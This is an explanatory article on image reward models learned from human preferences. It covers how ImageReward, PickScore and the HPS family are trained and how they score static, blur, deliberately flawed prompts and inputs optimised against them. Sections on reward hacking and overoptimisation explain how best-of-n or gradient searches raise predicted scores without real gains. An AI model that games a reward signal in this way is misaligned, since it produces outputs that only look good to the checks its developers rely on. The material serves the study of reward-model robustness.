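# How reward models learned from human preferences respond to noise images and optimised inputs

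## How reward models learn from human preferences

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of several outputs people would prefer. To train it, developers ask people to compare pictures, texts or video clips side by side and choose the better one, then adjust the network until its scores match most of those choices. The trained network can give any new output a single numerical score without a person judging it. Researchers use these scores to pick the best picture from a batch and to train image generators to produce pictures that score higher.

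A reward model will score anything in the right format. One built for pictures will score a portrait, a plain grey square or a frame of coloured static, although the people whose comparisons trained it probably never saw the last two. If someone then trains a generator to raise the score, the generator can drift towards pictures that score high but look wrong. Both problems come from how the reward model learns to assign scores.

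### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks, using it to teach software agents Atari games and simulated robot movements. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose one, called a tie, or marked the pair as impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Only the pairs they could compare went into a database, each with a label that put all the weight on the chosen clip, or half on each clip for a tie.

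The procedure for pictures is much the same. A generator makes two or more pictures from one prompt (the text describing the wanted picture), and a person picks the best or ranks them all. A ranking of nine pictures gives up to 36 pairs.

The next step fits a score to the choices. Write r(A) for the score of picture A and r(B) for that of picture B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then

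P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. Elo ratings in chess use a similar formula to convert the difference between two players' points into the chance that one beats the other. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the pairwise preference loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all comparisons.

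Suppose the prompt is "a lighthouse at dusk" and the network currently scores picture A at 1.2 and picture B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The loss for this pair is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person chose B. Training then raises the chosen picture's score and lowers the other's, making a larger change when the predicted chance of that choice was lower. If a hundred people judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's, because that gap gives a predicted chance of about 0.73.

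When every rater prefers the same option, no finite gap between the two options' scores minimises the loss, because widening the gap always lowers it a little further. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits how much a careless click on an obvious pair can add to the loss.

Adding 100 to both lighthouse scores makes them 101.2 and 100.2, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that two reward functions produce identical preference probabilities if they differ only by some function of the prompt. Raising every lighthouse score by 100 and lowering every cat score by 7 would therefore not affect any comparison between pictures of the same prompt. Because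 the comparisons determine only differences within a prompt, the zero point is a convention, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero. The scores in *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced an image reward model of the same name, roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a score of 2 is high only relative to the pictures used to set that average. The comparisons do constrain the scale of the scores. Doubling the lighthouse scores to 2.4 and 0.4 would raise the predicted probability to 0.88, which fits a 73-to-27 vote less well.

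The free constant is the mildest case of a wider problem. Several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

### ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS family

Three lines of image reward models appeared in the spring of 2023, each built on a network that already relates pictures to captions. CLIP, the most common choice, turns the picture and the text each into a list of numbers. The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the better the match. BLIP, a later network of a similar kind, can also feed the picture's features into the part that processes the text.

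In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a small scoring head to BLIP so that it outputs a single number. Their prompts and pictures came from DiffusionDB, an open collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the images generated from them. Annotators saw four to nine pictures per prompt. They first rated each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for faults such as "too blurred to see objects". Then they ranked the set. Two months of annotation produced 136,892 usable pairs. The model overfitted quickly, and the researchers got the best results by keeping 70% of BLIP's transformer layers fixed during training.

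PickScore is trained on choices that volunteers made in a web application built for *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023). A user writes a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. A new picture then replaces the loser, and the user chooses again. The score is the inner product of CLIP's picture and text vectors, multiplied by a learned constant. To keep popular prompts from dominating the training, the developers gave each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred. The dataset also records which anonymous user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to fit separate preferences for the 631 users with the most comparisons.

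In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the Human Preference Score (HPS) by training CLIP on users' choices from the chat logs of the Stable Foundation's Discord server. Users there sent a prompt to a bot, received up to four pictures, and sent their favourite back for refinement. The score is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the picture and text vectors, so it always lies between −100 and 100.

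For the second version, *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 contractors and used a wider range of generators. They also used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts, because about 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB named a single artist, Greg Rutkowski. ImageReward's data also come from DiffusionDB but were not cleaned in this way, so it may score fantasy illustration more highly.

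The third version, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a larger network that processes pictures and language together. The model outputs a mean and a spread for each picture instead of a single score. The spread is meant to account for disagreement and error among annotators. The newest version found, *HPSv3++* (2026), adds about 212,000 comparisons of pictures from the recent generator Qwen-Image, on the grounds that reward models trained on pictures from older generators misjudge those from newer ones.

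| Reward model | Starting network | Human choices | Pictures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | Stable Diffusion pictures from DiffusionDB | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 training pairs | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPS, first version | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25,205 choices among two to four pictures | 98,807 Stable Diffusion pictures | Wu and colleagues |
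| HPS v2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 pairs, 645,090 of them for training | 433,760 pictures: four generators in training, five more in testing, and about 28,000 photographs | Wu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million pairs | 1.08 million pictures: 16 generators and about 58,000 photographs | Ma and colleagues |

Almost all the images in the table are finished pictures from a generator. Photographs make up about 6.5% of the images behind HPS v2 and about 5% of those behind HPSv3, and the other three models have none. Nobody lists static, blank frames or unfinished pictures as a source. Xu and colleagues explain that unfinished pictures are missing because a person can judge a picture properly only once the generator has removed all the noise from it. Blur is a partial exception because the annotators could mark it as a fault, but they marked it less often than distorted bodies (about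 21% on average across prompt categories) or repeated objects (about 3%).

The models predict human preferences on pictures of this kind about as well as a person does. ImageReward agrees with the human choice on 65.1% of test pairs, and two annotators agree with each other on 65.3%. PickScore scores 70.5%, human experts 68.0% and random guessing 56.8%, under a rule that gives half a point when either the guess or the label is a tie. PickScore is "superhuman", as Kirstain and colleagues call it, only in a narrow sense, because the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind.

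HPS v2 scores higher still, 83.3% on its own test set, but that set contains easier pairs. Annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when choosing between images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when choosing between images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. All these percentages were measured on pictures much like the training pictures, so they don't show how the models respond to static.

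### Predicted reward, intended reward and search

The predicted reward is the score a reward model gives an output. The intended reward is how the people whose judgements the model imitates would judge that output after inspecting it carefully. The two can differ even for ordinary pictures, because annotators who choose in a few seconds may miss a sixth finger that they would catch on a careful look. Where a third of annotators disagree with each other, the intended reward is itself only a tendency in people's judgements.

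An out-of-distribution input is one whose kind was absent from the reward model's training data or very rare in it. A noise image, whose pixels come from a random number generator, is a clear case. A picture from an image generator newer than the training data is a less clear case, though *HPSv3++* in effect treats it as out-of-distribution.

How an input was chosen matters as much as how strange it is. If someone feeds a reward model static or a heavily blurred photograph without knowing how it will score, the score may be far too high or far too low, but nothing has selected for an error in either direction. An optimised input comes from a search for high scores, in which someone generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best and perhaps starts again from those. The search favours pictures that the reward model overrates as much as it favours good ones.

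Suppose a thousand pictures are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. A picture chosen at random has an expected error of zero, but the picture with the highest score has an expected error of about 1.6.

Real data show traces of this. *ImageReward* reports in its appendices a test in which three reward models each picked the best of 64 pictures per prompt, and people compared the picks with ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both ImageReward and PickScore clearly helped, as people preferred ImageReward's picks 73.3% of the time and PickScore's 72.2% of the time. But the average ImageReward score was 0.11 for the ordinary output, 0.70 for PickScore's picks and 1.34 for ImageReward's own. Just over half of the apparent gain from ImageReward's picks therefore came with hardly any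 extra preference over the ordinary output. That part of the gain still had some value, since ImageReward's picks won 676 comparisons overall and PickScore's won 620.

A search over 64 candidates is mild. Researchers call it reward hacking when a search raises the predicted reward without raising the intended reward, and overoptimisation when the search continues after the intended reward starts to fall.

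### Starting noise, gradients and KL divergence

Most of the generators in the table are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to existing pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from random numbers, called the starting noise, and removes part of the noise at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the result into pixels.

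Xu and colleagues generated images in 40 denoising steps and used ImageReward to score the network's prediction of the final image at each step. All the scores were low up to step 15, and the scores distinguished good results from bad ones only from about step 30.

The generator turns starting noise into a picture, whereas a noise image goes straight to the reward model. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so drawing it many times and keeping the highest-scoring picture is already a search. Kirstain and colleagues did this while also varying the wording of the prompt, and raters preferred PickScore's choice to the generator's plain output 71.4% of the time.

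Using a gradient to search for high-scoring pictures is much faster than trying pictures at random. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and we can use calculus to work backwards through it and find how much the score would change if any one number in the input rose slightly. Together, these rates of change are the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Training uses the same technique to adjust the network's weights while the pictures stay fixed, whereas the search adjusts the picture and keeps the weights fixed.

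A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Suppose that each runs from 0 to 1, and that the score changes at a rate of only 0.0001, up or down, per unit change in each number. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would then add about 0.79, if the rates stay constant over that step. The shift is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, while the gain is most of a standard deviation on ImageReward's scale. Xu and colleagues extended the calculation of these rates to the generator that made the picture, and used it to adjust the generator's weights.

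KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let Q(y) be the probability that the original generator produces picture y for a given prompt, and P(y) the probability after optimisation. The divergence of P from Q is the sum, over all possible pictures, of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as the optimised generator favours pictures that the original rarely produced. If the original generator makes two pictures equally often and the optimised one makes them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions changes it to about 0.51.

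The same quantity is also used to train reward models. Kirstain and colleagues write PickScore's loss as the divergence between the human label and the predicted preference. For the lighthouse pair, with a label of 1 for A and a prediction of 0.73, the loss is 0.31, the same as the pairwise loss above. If the label were a tie and the prediction stayed the same, the loss would be 0.12. It would reach zero if the two scores were equal.

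KL divergence is more commonly used to limit how far a model moves from its original version during training. Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard objective for language models as maximising the average predicted reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They explain that the penalty keeps the language model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops the language model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also uses KL divergence to measure the shift from the initial model.

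The best solution to that objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant from the lighthouse example cancels in the rescaling, but errors in the differences between rewards do not. With β at 1, a picture whose reward is 1 too high becomes about 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to other pictures. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

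## Why training leaves scores far from the data unsettled

More comparisons make a reward model's scores more accurate on images like the ones people compared. They may not improve its scores on noise images, because a choice between two finished pictures contains no information about how a noise image should score. Those scores therefore depend on things other than human preferences.

### Two rewards that fit every comparison

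Suppose two numbers describe every picture: q, how good people find it apart from any static, and z, the amount of static in it, from 0 for none to 1 for nothing else. The reward model computes

r = q + c × z

where c is a weight that training can adjust. No training picture contains static, so z is always 0. The two lighthouse pictures have q of 1.2 and 0.2, and their scores differ by 1 whatever c is. A model with c = 100 and a model with c = −100 therefore predict the same probability for every comparison in the dataset and reach the same loss. Now show both models a frame of pure static with q = −2. The first gives it 98 and the second gives it −102. With c at plus or minus a million they would fit the comparisons just as well and disagree by two million.

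The comparisons leave c at its starting value, because the gradient of the loss with respect to c is proportional to the difference in z between the two pictures of a pair, and that difference is always zero. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In this example it would pull c towards zero and give the static a sensible score of −2. That would be a lucky result of the training method, since no person ever compared static with anything. Researchers call the tendencies that come from a network's design and training method its inductive bias.

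A trace of static in the training pictures would help a little. If picture A had a small amount of static, z = 0.01, then c = 100 would add 1 to its score and raise the predicted chance that people prefer it from 0.73 to 0.88, which could be checked against the votes. But the votes would settle only the effect of a trace, and the score of a full frame of static would still depend on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the amount.

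Skalse and colleagues prove that, for agents that move between states, even unlimited comparisons of complete runs cannot determine the reward for steps that no run can reach. If developers learn a reward in one environment and apply it in another with very different reachable states, they have no guarantee that it is correct, and the result depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias. The proof treats each step's reward as a separate number, whereas a neural network uses the same weights to score every image. Training on portraits therefore does change the network's score for noise images, but not necessarily to the correct one.

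Text reward models show the same effect in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares 25 that had nearly equal accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Two models agreed substantially less often if their pretraining, the initial general training on text, had started from different random numbers. Some of what the models did on unfamiliar text came from choices that no annotator made, like c in the example. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models with similar accuracy can produce language models of different quality when developers optimise against them.

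A highly accurate model can still make errors on familiar kinds of input. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary between the two classes was wrong along most of its axes, so some points on the spheres were misclassified. These points were too rare to turn up by chance, but a search could look for them.

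### ReLU networks far from the data

Inductive bias is easiest to work out for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For any given picture, some units pass on their input and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values. When a unit switches, the constant and weights change. The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

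Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, which moves it along a straight path. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions. A straight path can't leave a convex region and come back, so it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, every output changes at a constant rate.

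This leads to extreme confidence in a classifier, which gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the "cat" score becomes 0.5 + 0.3t and the "dog" score becomes 0.2 + 0.1t, so the difference is 0.3 + 0.2t. With only these two classes, the network's confidence in "cat" is 62% at t = 1, 91% at t = 10 and 99.997% at t = 50. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 100% for almost any starting input, provided no two classes have identical weights in the final region. When they scaled up random noise, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

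Only part of this theorem carries over to a reward model. Along the ray, a ReLU reward model's score also eventually follows a straight line, a + bt, which rises forever if b is positive and falls forever if b is negative. A classifier always ends up confident because some class must have the steepest line, but a reward model has only one line, which can go either way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a strange input to score high.

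*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that small ReLU networks become linear almost as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data. It also proves that very wide two-layer networks converge to a line whose slope b depends on the training data and on the direction in which the input moves away from it. If sharper pictures won more comparisons right up to the sharpest in the dataset, a network of this kind could keep raising the score as pictures were sharpened further, even once they looked harsh.

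Many newer networks use smooth units such as GELU, which behaves like ReLU for large inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

### Limits on pixels and scores

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so multiplying an image by 50 usually doesn't produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. Within that range, any one trained network has a highest and a lowest score. The disagreement in the example above is unlimited only across the different models that fit the same comparisons.

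Networks can make large errors even when input values are limited to a finite range. Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled-up noise to values between 0 and 1. Across four datasets, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped inputs. When the noise is scaled by a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about seven in eight values to full brightness, producing a nearly white, speckled image that any image viewer could display.

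Some reward models have tighter limits on their scores. HPS is based on a cosine, so its score stays between −100 and 100 for any picture. PickScore likewise stays between plus and minus its learned constant, as long as the picture and text vectors both have length 1. These models can still rank pictures in the wrong order. If a frame of static has a cosine of 0.24 with "a lighthouse at dusk" and a good painting of a lighthouse has 0.22, HPS gives the static 24 and the painting 22. Both scores look normal, but anyone who picks the highest-scoring picture gets static. ImageReward doesn't use a cosine, so this limit doesn't apply to its score.

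Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers like those in CLIP and BLIP, also limits output growth. It rescales a list of numbers inside the network to a fixed average and spread, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output within a limit for every possible input. They also show that without the layer, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. In their tests on simple curves, ordinary networks with two 128-unit layers continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

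This result is reassuring about runaway scores, but its proof assumes training on numerical targets with squared error. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such targets, and when every vote on a pair favours the same item, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores. The limit also depends on the training process, since a good fit to the data does not guarantee it. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

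Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, that networks' predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. They tested classifiers and other predictors on eight image and text datasets. The constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. The researchers traced this to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the network's fixed offsets determined the output. They name adversarial inputs as an exception.

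For a reward model, this would mean that different kinds of static get similar scores, but those scores could be above or below the scores of good pictures. Only differences between scores affect the loss in pairwise training, so no constant score is better than any other.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a text reward model. The researchers scrambled summaries by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. With light scrambling, the model's accuracy in choosing between two summaries fell faster than its confidence, leaving it overconfident. With heavy scrambling, its confidence also fell and closely matched its accuracy. That is good behaviour when both summaries are nonsense, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model would prefer nonsense to a good summary.

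### Many small changes that add up

A search can find errors even close to the data. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives a badly wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that such inputs exist because networks behave too much like linear formulas in a space with very many dimensions.

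If the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving each value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, as in the 512 by 512 example, raises it by ε × m × n. A larger picture therefore allows a larger gain, even though no pixel changes more than before.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear score gives each value a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, and each value changes by ε = 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file. If every change is in the direction that raises the score, each adds about 0.0000039, and together they add about 0.59.

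Now change every value by one level again, but choose up or down by coin toss. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of values:

0.001 × (1/255) × √150,528 ≈ 0.0015

The favourable pattern therefore moves the score 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as a typical random pattern of the same strength. Even the best of a million random patterns would gain only about 0.007. To match the favourable pattern, a pattern with typical random signs would have to change every value by 388 brightness levels, which is more than the 256 levels available in an image file.

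The factor is a little smaller when the weights differ in size. For example, it is about 310 if they follow a bell curve centred on zero. It grows with the size of the picture, to about 887 for equal weights at 512 by 512 pixels.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole noise image. If each value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the score typically differs from that of a plain mid-grey image by about 0.11. Setting each value to 1 where its weight is positive and 0 where it is negative would put the score about 75 above mid-grey. Both images look like static to a person and are far from any training image, but only the second is built from the weights. In a linear model, then, being far from the training images does little by itself to change the score.

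Real classifiers show a similar contrast between random noise and optimised inputs. Hein and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 network smoothed noise, and its average confidence in its top class was 0.825. When they searched near each noise image for the input that gave the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.000. For their digit network, the average rose from 0.463 to 1.000. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on inputs with random noise added. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise, because random noise almost never points in the direction that causes errors.

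One result from Goodfellow and colleagues seems to contradict this. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 inputs of random noise, and it assigned a digit with more than 50% confidence to 98.35% of them. But the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so many values fell outside the valid pixel range, and any of the ten digits counted as an error. A reward model has only one output, so the closer comparison is how often noise lands in one class chosen beforehand. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, about half of the false detections were for frogs and none were for aeroplanes. After a single gradient step towards "aeroplane", 24.7% of noise images were falsely detected as aeroplanes.

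### Where the linear account fails

The worked example assumes that the weights stay fixed while the picture changes. In a real network they change whenever a unit switches on or off, which happens often even over short distances. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every such switch along a straight line between two pictures. The linear account is exactly right only if a test picture and its adversarial version lie in the same region, within which no unit switches. In their experiments, the line between the two pictures crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction.

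The many crossings matter because neighbouring regions had different slopes. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average. A forecast such as "0.59 for one brightness level" could therefore be badly wrong for a real reward model. The counting argument still holds: many small changes chosen to push the same way can achieve far more than random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues' examples used one gradient and one step, and most of them worked. A longer search can recompute the gradient as it goes.

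An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account attributes this to networks learning similar weights from similar data. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which is more agreement than random quirks of individual networks would produce.

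### Features that predict choices but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that pictures contain patterns that help predict the right label but are so faint or intricate that people don't notice them. They call these patterns non-robust features because a small change to the pixels can erase or reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy doesn't penalise it for using these features.

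"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" draws its evidence from an experiment with deliberately mislabelled training data. The researchers might alter a photograph of a bird slightly until a network classifies it as a bicycle, then label it "bicycle". To a person, the new training set is full of birds labelled as bicycles and bicycles labelled as birds. A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for real birds and bicycles.

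A reward model could learn such features from human choices. The HPS v2 annotators, for example, nearly always preferred Stable Diffusion 2.0 to GLIDE. If Stable Diffusion's decoder leaves a faint, regular texture in its pictures, a network could predict many of those choices by detecting the texture, even though no annotator noticed or cared about it. This is a guess about HPS v2. In the static example, the comparisons did not constrain the weight on static at all, but here they would push the weight on the texture upwards. More comparisons of the same two generators would strengthen the error, and a search could raise the score by adding more texture.

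Researchers still dispute how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that these features are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of pictures from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial inputs that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

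A second reward model trained on the same comparisons from a different starting point would probably not share the first model's blind spot, so comparing their scores could reveal it. If both models had learned the same texture, they would agree on the wrong score, so finding that error would require a different check. The disagreements between models in *Helping or Herding?* suggest that many errors on unfamiliar text are specific to individual models, but they can't reveal errors that all 25 models share.

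## Scores given to noise, blur and other unusual images

A reward model can give a picture the wrong score even when nobody has searched for its mistakes. Researchers first measured how networks respond to noise images by testing image classifiers, years before the first image reward models.

### Classifiers that were confident about static

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it Gaussian noise, static whose values follow a bell curve. The network misclassified only 1.69% of real digits, but on noise it gave its top-ranked digit an average probability of 91%. Two networks trained on small colour photographs, one with ten classes and one with a hundred, both averaged 77% on noise.

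This happens partly because converting class scores into probabilities turns a modest lead into near certainty. With ten classes, a class that scores 4.5 above nine tied others gets a probability of 91%. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so the only output from a digit classifier that can mean "none of these" is an even spread across the digits.

The confidence scores were misleading in absolute terms but still useful for comparing images. A randomly chosen, correctly recognised digit had a higher confidence than a random image of Gaussian noise 90% of the time. The figure was 97% for the network that sorted photographs into ten classes and 88% for the one that sorted them into a hundred. Printed letters were harder to distinguish from digits than noise was. Their average confidence was 92%, and the digit had the higher confidence only 85% of the time.

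Later work supports both findings. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the data and the network, compared with 50% for guessing. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) again found high confidence on random images in a conventional digit-recognition network. When the network was rebuilt from units that respond only near the training data, its confidence in each digit was about 10% for nearly all such images.

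A reward model doesn't choose between classes, so we can't infer from these results whether it would score static high or low. They are still a reason to compare its score for static with its scores for good pictures, because someone using the scores to pick a picture from a batch would make the same comparison.

### Static and blur under reward models

We know of no published scores for pure static from ImageReward, PickScore, any version of HPS or the LAION aesthetic predictor. The LAION predictor is a small network that rates how attractive a picture is from its CLIP image embedding, without using a prompt. It learned from ratings instead of comparisons, but researchers often use it alongside reward models. All these models are public and the test is simple, so someone may well have run it. We can't predict the scores from theory, because they depend on each model's inductive bias unless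 its developers add noise to the training pictures.

The nearest evidence on noise images is that *ImageReward* reports low scores for a generator's early guesses at the final image. These guesses tend to be blurred and shapeless, unlike static.

The evidence on blur is better. For *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) made damaged versions of good pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion XL and of photographs of people in various poses. They blurred some to imitate an out-of-focus lens or fast movement. In others, they used software to locate hands, faces, limbs and torsos, and a generator to repaint one of these regions in a distorted form. A reward model passed if it scored the undamaged picture higher by a set margin. Smaller differences in either direction counted as ties.

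When ties are excluded, HPS v2.1 (a later release of HPS v2) scored the undamaged picture higher in 93.5% of pairs, the aesthetic predictor in 92.5%, PickScore in 89.6% and ImageReward in 81.8%. When ties count as failures, PickScore did best at 83.8%, while HPS v2.1 dropped to 67.3% and ImageReward to 63.5%.

Together, the two sets of figures suggest that HPS v2.1 scored the damaged picture clearly higher in roughly 5% of pairs, PickScore in 10% and ImageReward in 14%. HPS v2.1 made few clear mistakes, but its scores were too close to call in about 28% of pairs.

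These reward models usually give damaged pictures lower scores, as they should. Training on human choices probably helps, because a CLIP network without it reached only 68.4%, excluding ties. That comparison is loose, since PickScore and HPS v2.1 start from larger versions of CLIP. Human ratings in *ImageReward* also suggest that the training helps, since the pictures ImageReward ranked last had a lower average rating than those ranked last by CLIP, BLIP or the aesthetic predictor.

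The averages from *MJ-Bench* combine blur with distorted bodies, so they don't show which caused more errors. Distortion may be the harder case, because *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that common reward models fail to penalise structural faults in pictures from trained generators.

### When the prompt asks for a bad picture

In *MJ-Bench*, the undamaged picture is always the right answer. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the user wants a picture most people would rate poorly. They argue against training every image generator towards one standard of beauty.

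The images were generated from 300 captions in COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, two to four qualities, such as lighting, colour or clarity, were drawn from a list of twelve. The language model Qwen3-VL then rewrote the caption to specify a poor version of those qualities. Ten image generators each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewrite.

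Qwen3-VL also judged which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten caption. Its judgements agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers dropped tied pairs and measured how often each reward model, given the rewritten caption, scored the better-fitting picture higher.

| Model | Undamaged picture scored higher, ties left out (Chen and colleagues) | Better-fitting picture scored higher (Guo and colleagues) |
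|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 89.6% | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 93.5% | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | not tested | 38.1% |

HPS v2.1 was the best of these models at giving damaged images lower scores, but when the prompt asked for a flawed picture it did little better than chance, and HPSv3 did worse than chance. BLIP reached 96.5% and CLIP 91.3% without any training on human preferences, so networks of this kind can handle the rewritten captions. Preference training therefore seems to have taught the reward models to discount part of the prompt.

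In one example from Guo and colleagues, the prompt was for a poorly lit, noise-filled picture. HPSv3 gave the noisy picture 0.17 and an ordinary picture made from the original caption 11.56. The noisy picture still had a subject, so its score doesn't show how HPSv3 would rate pure static. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ignoring the spread that HPSv3 also outputs, a gap that large means about one person in 88,000 would prefer the noisy picture. Two other examples have smaller gaps, 14.56 against 11.89 and 10.43 against 6.50.

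Well-known art can score low too. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished generated pictures typically get 10 to 15. The researchers also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset for studying personal taste in art. Their average was 5.86, which would rank tenth of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard of August 2025, below most modern generators. Many individual paintings had negative scores. Mismatched captions do not explain the low scores, because BLIP gave the paintings an average match score of 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones.

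Another test used 2,928 photographs from AVA, a collection drawn from photography websites. Each had deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or a similar effect. For each photograph, a generator made a clean picture of the same content from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against a caption that asked for the effect. The clean picture scored 5.90 higher on average, with a gap of about 8 for intentional blur and 13.2 for imitations of worn or faulty film.

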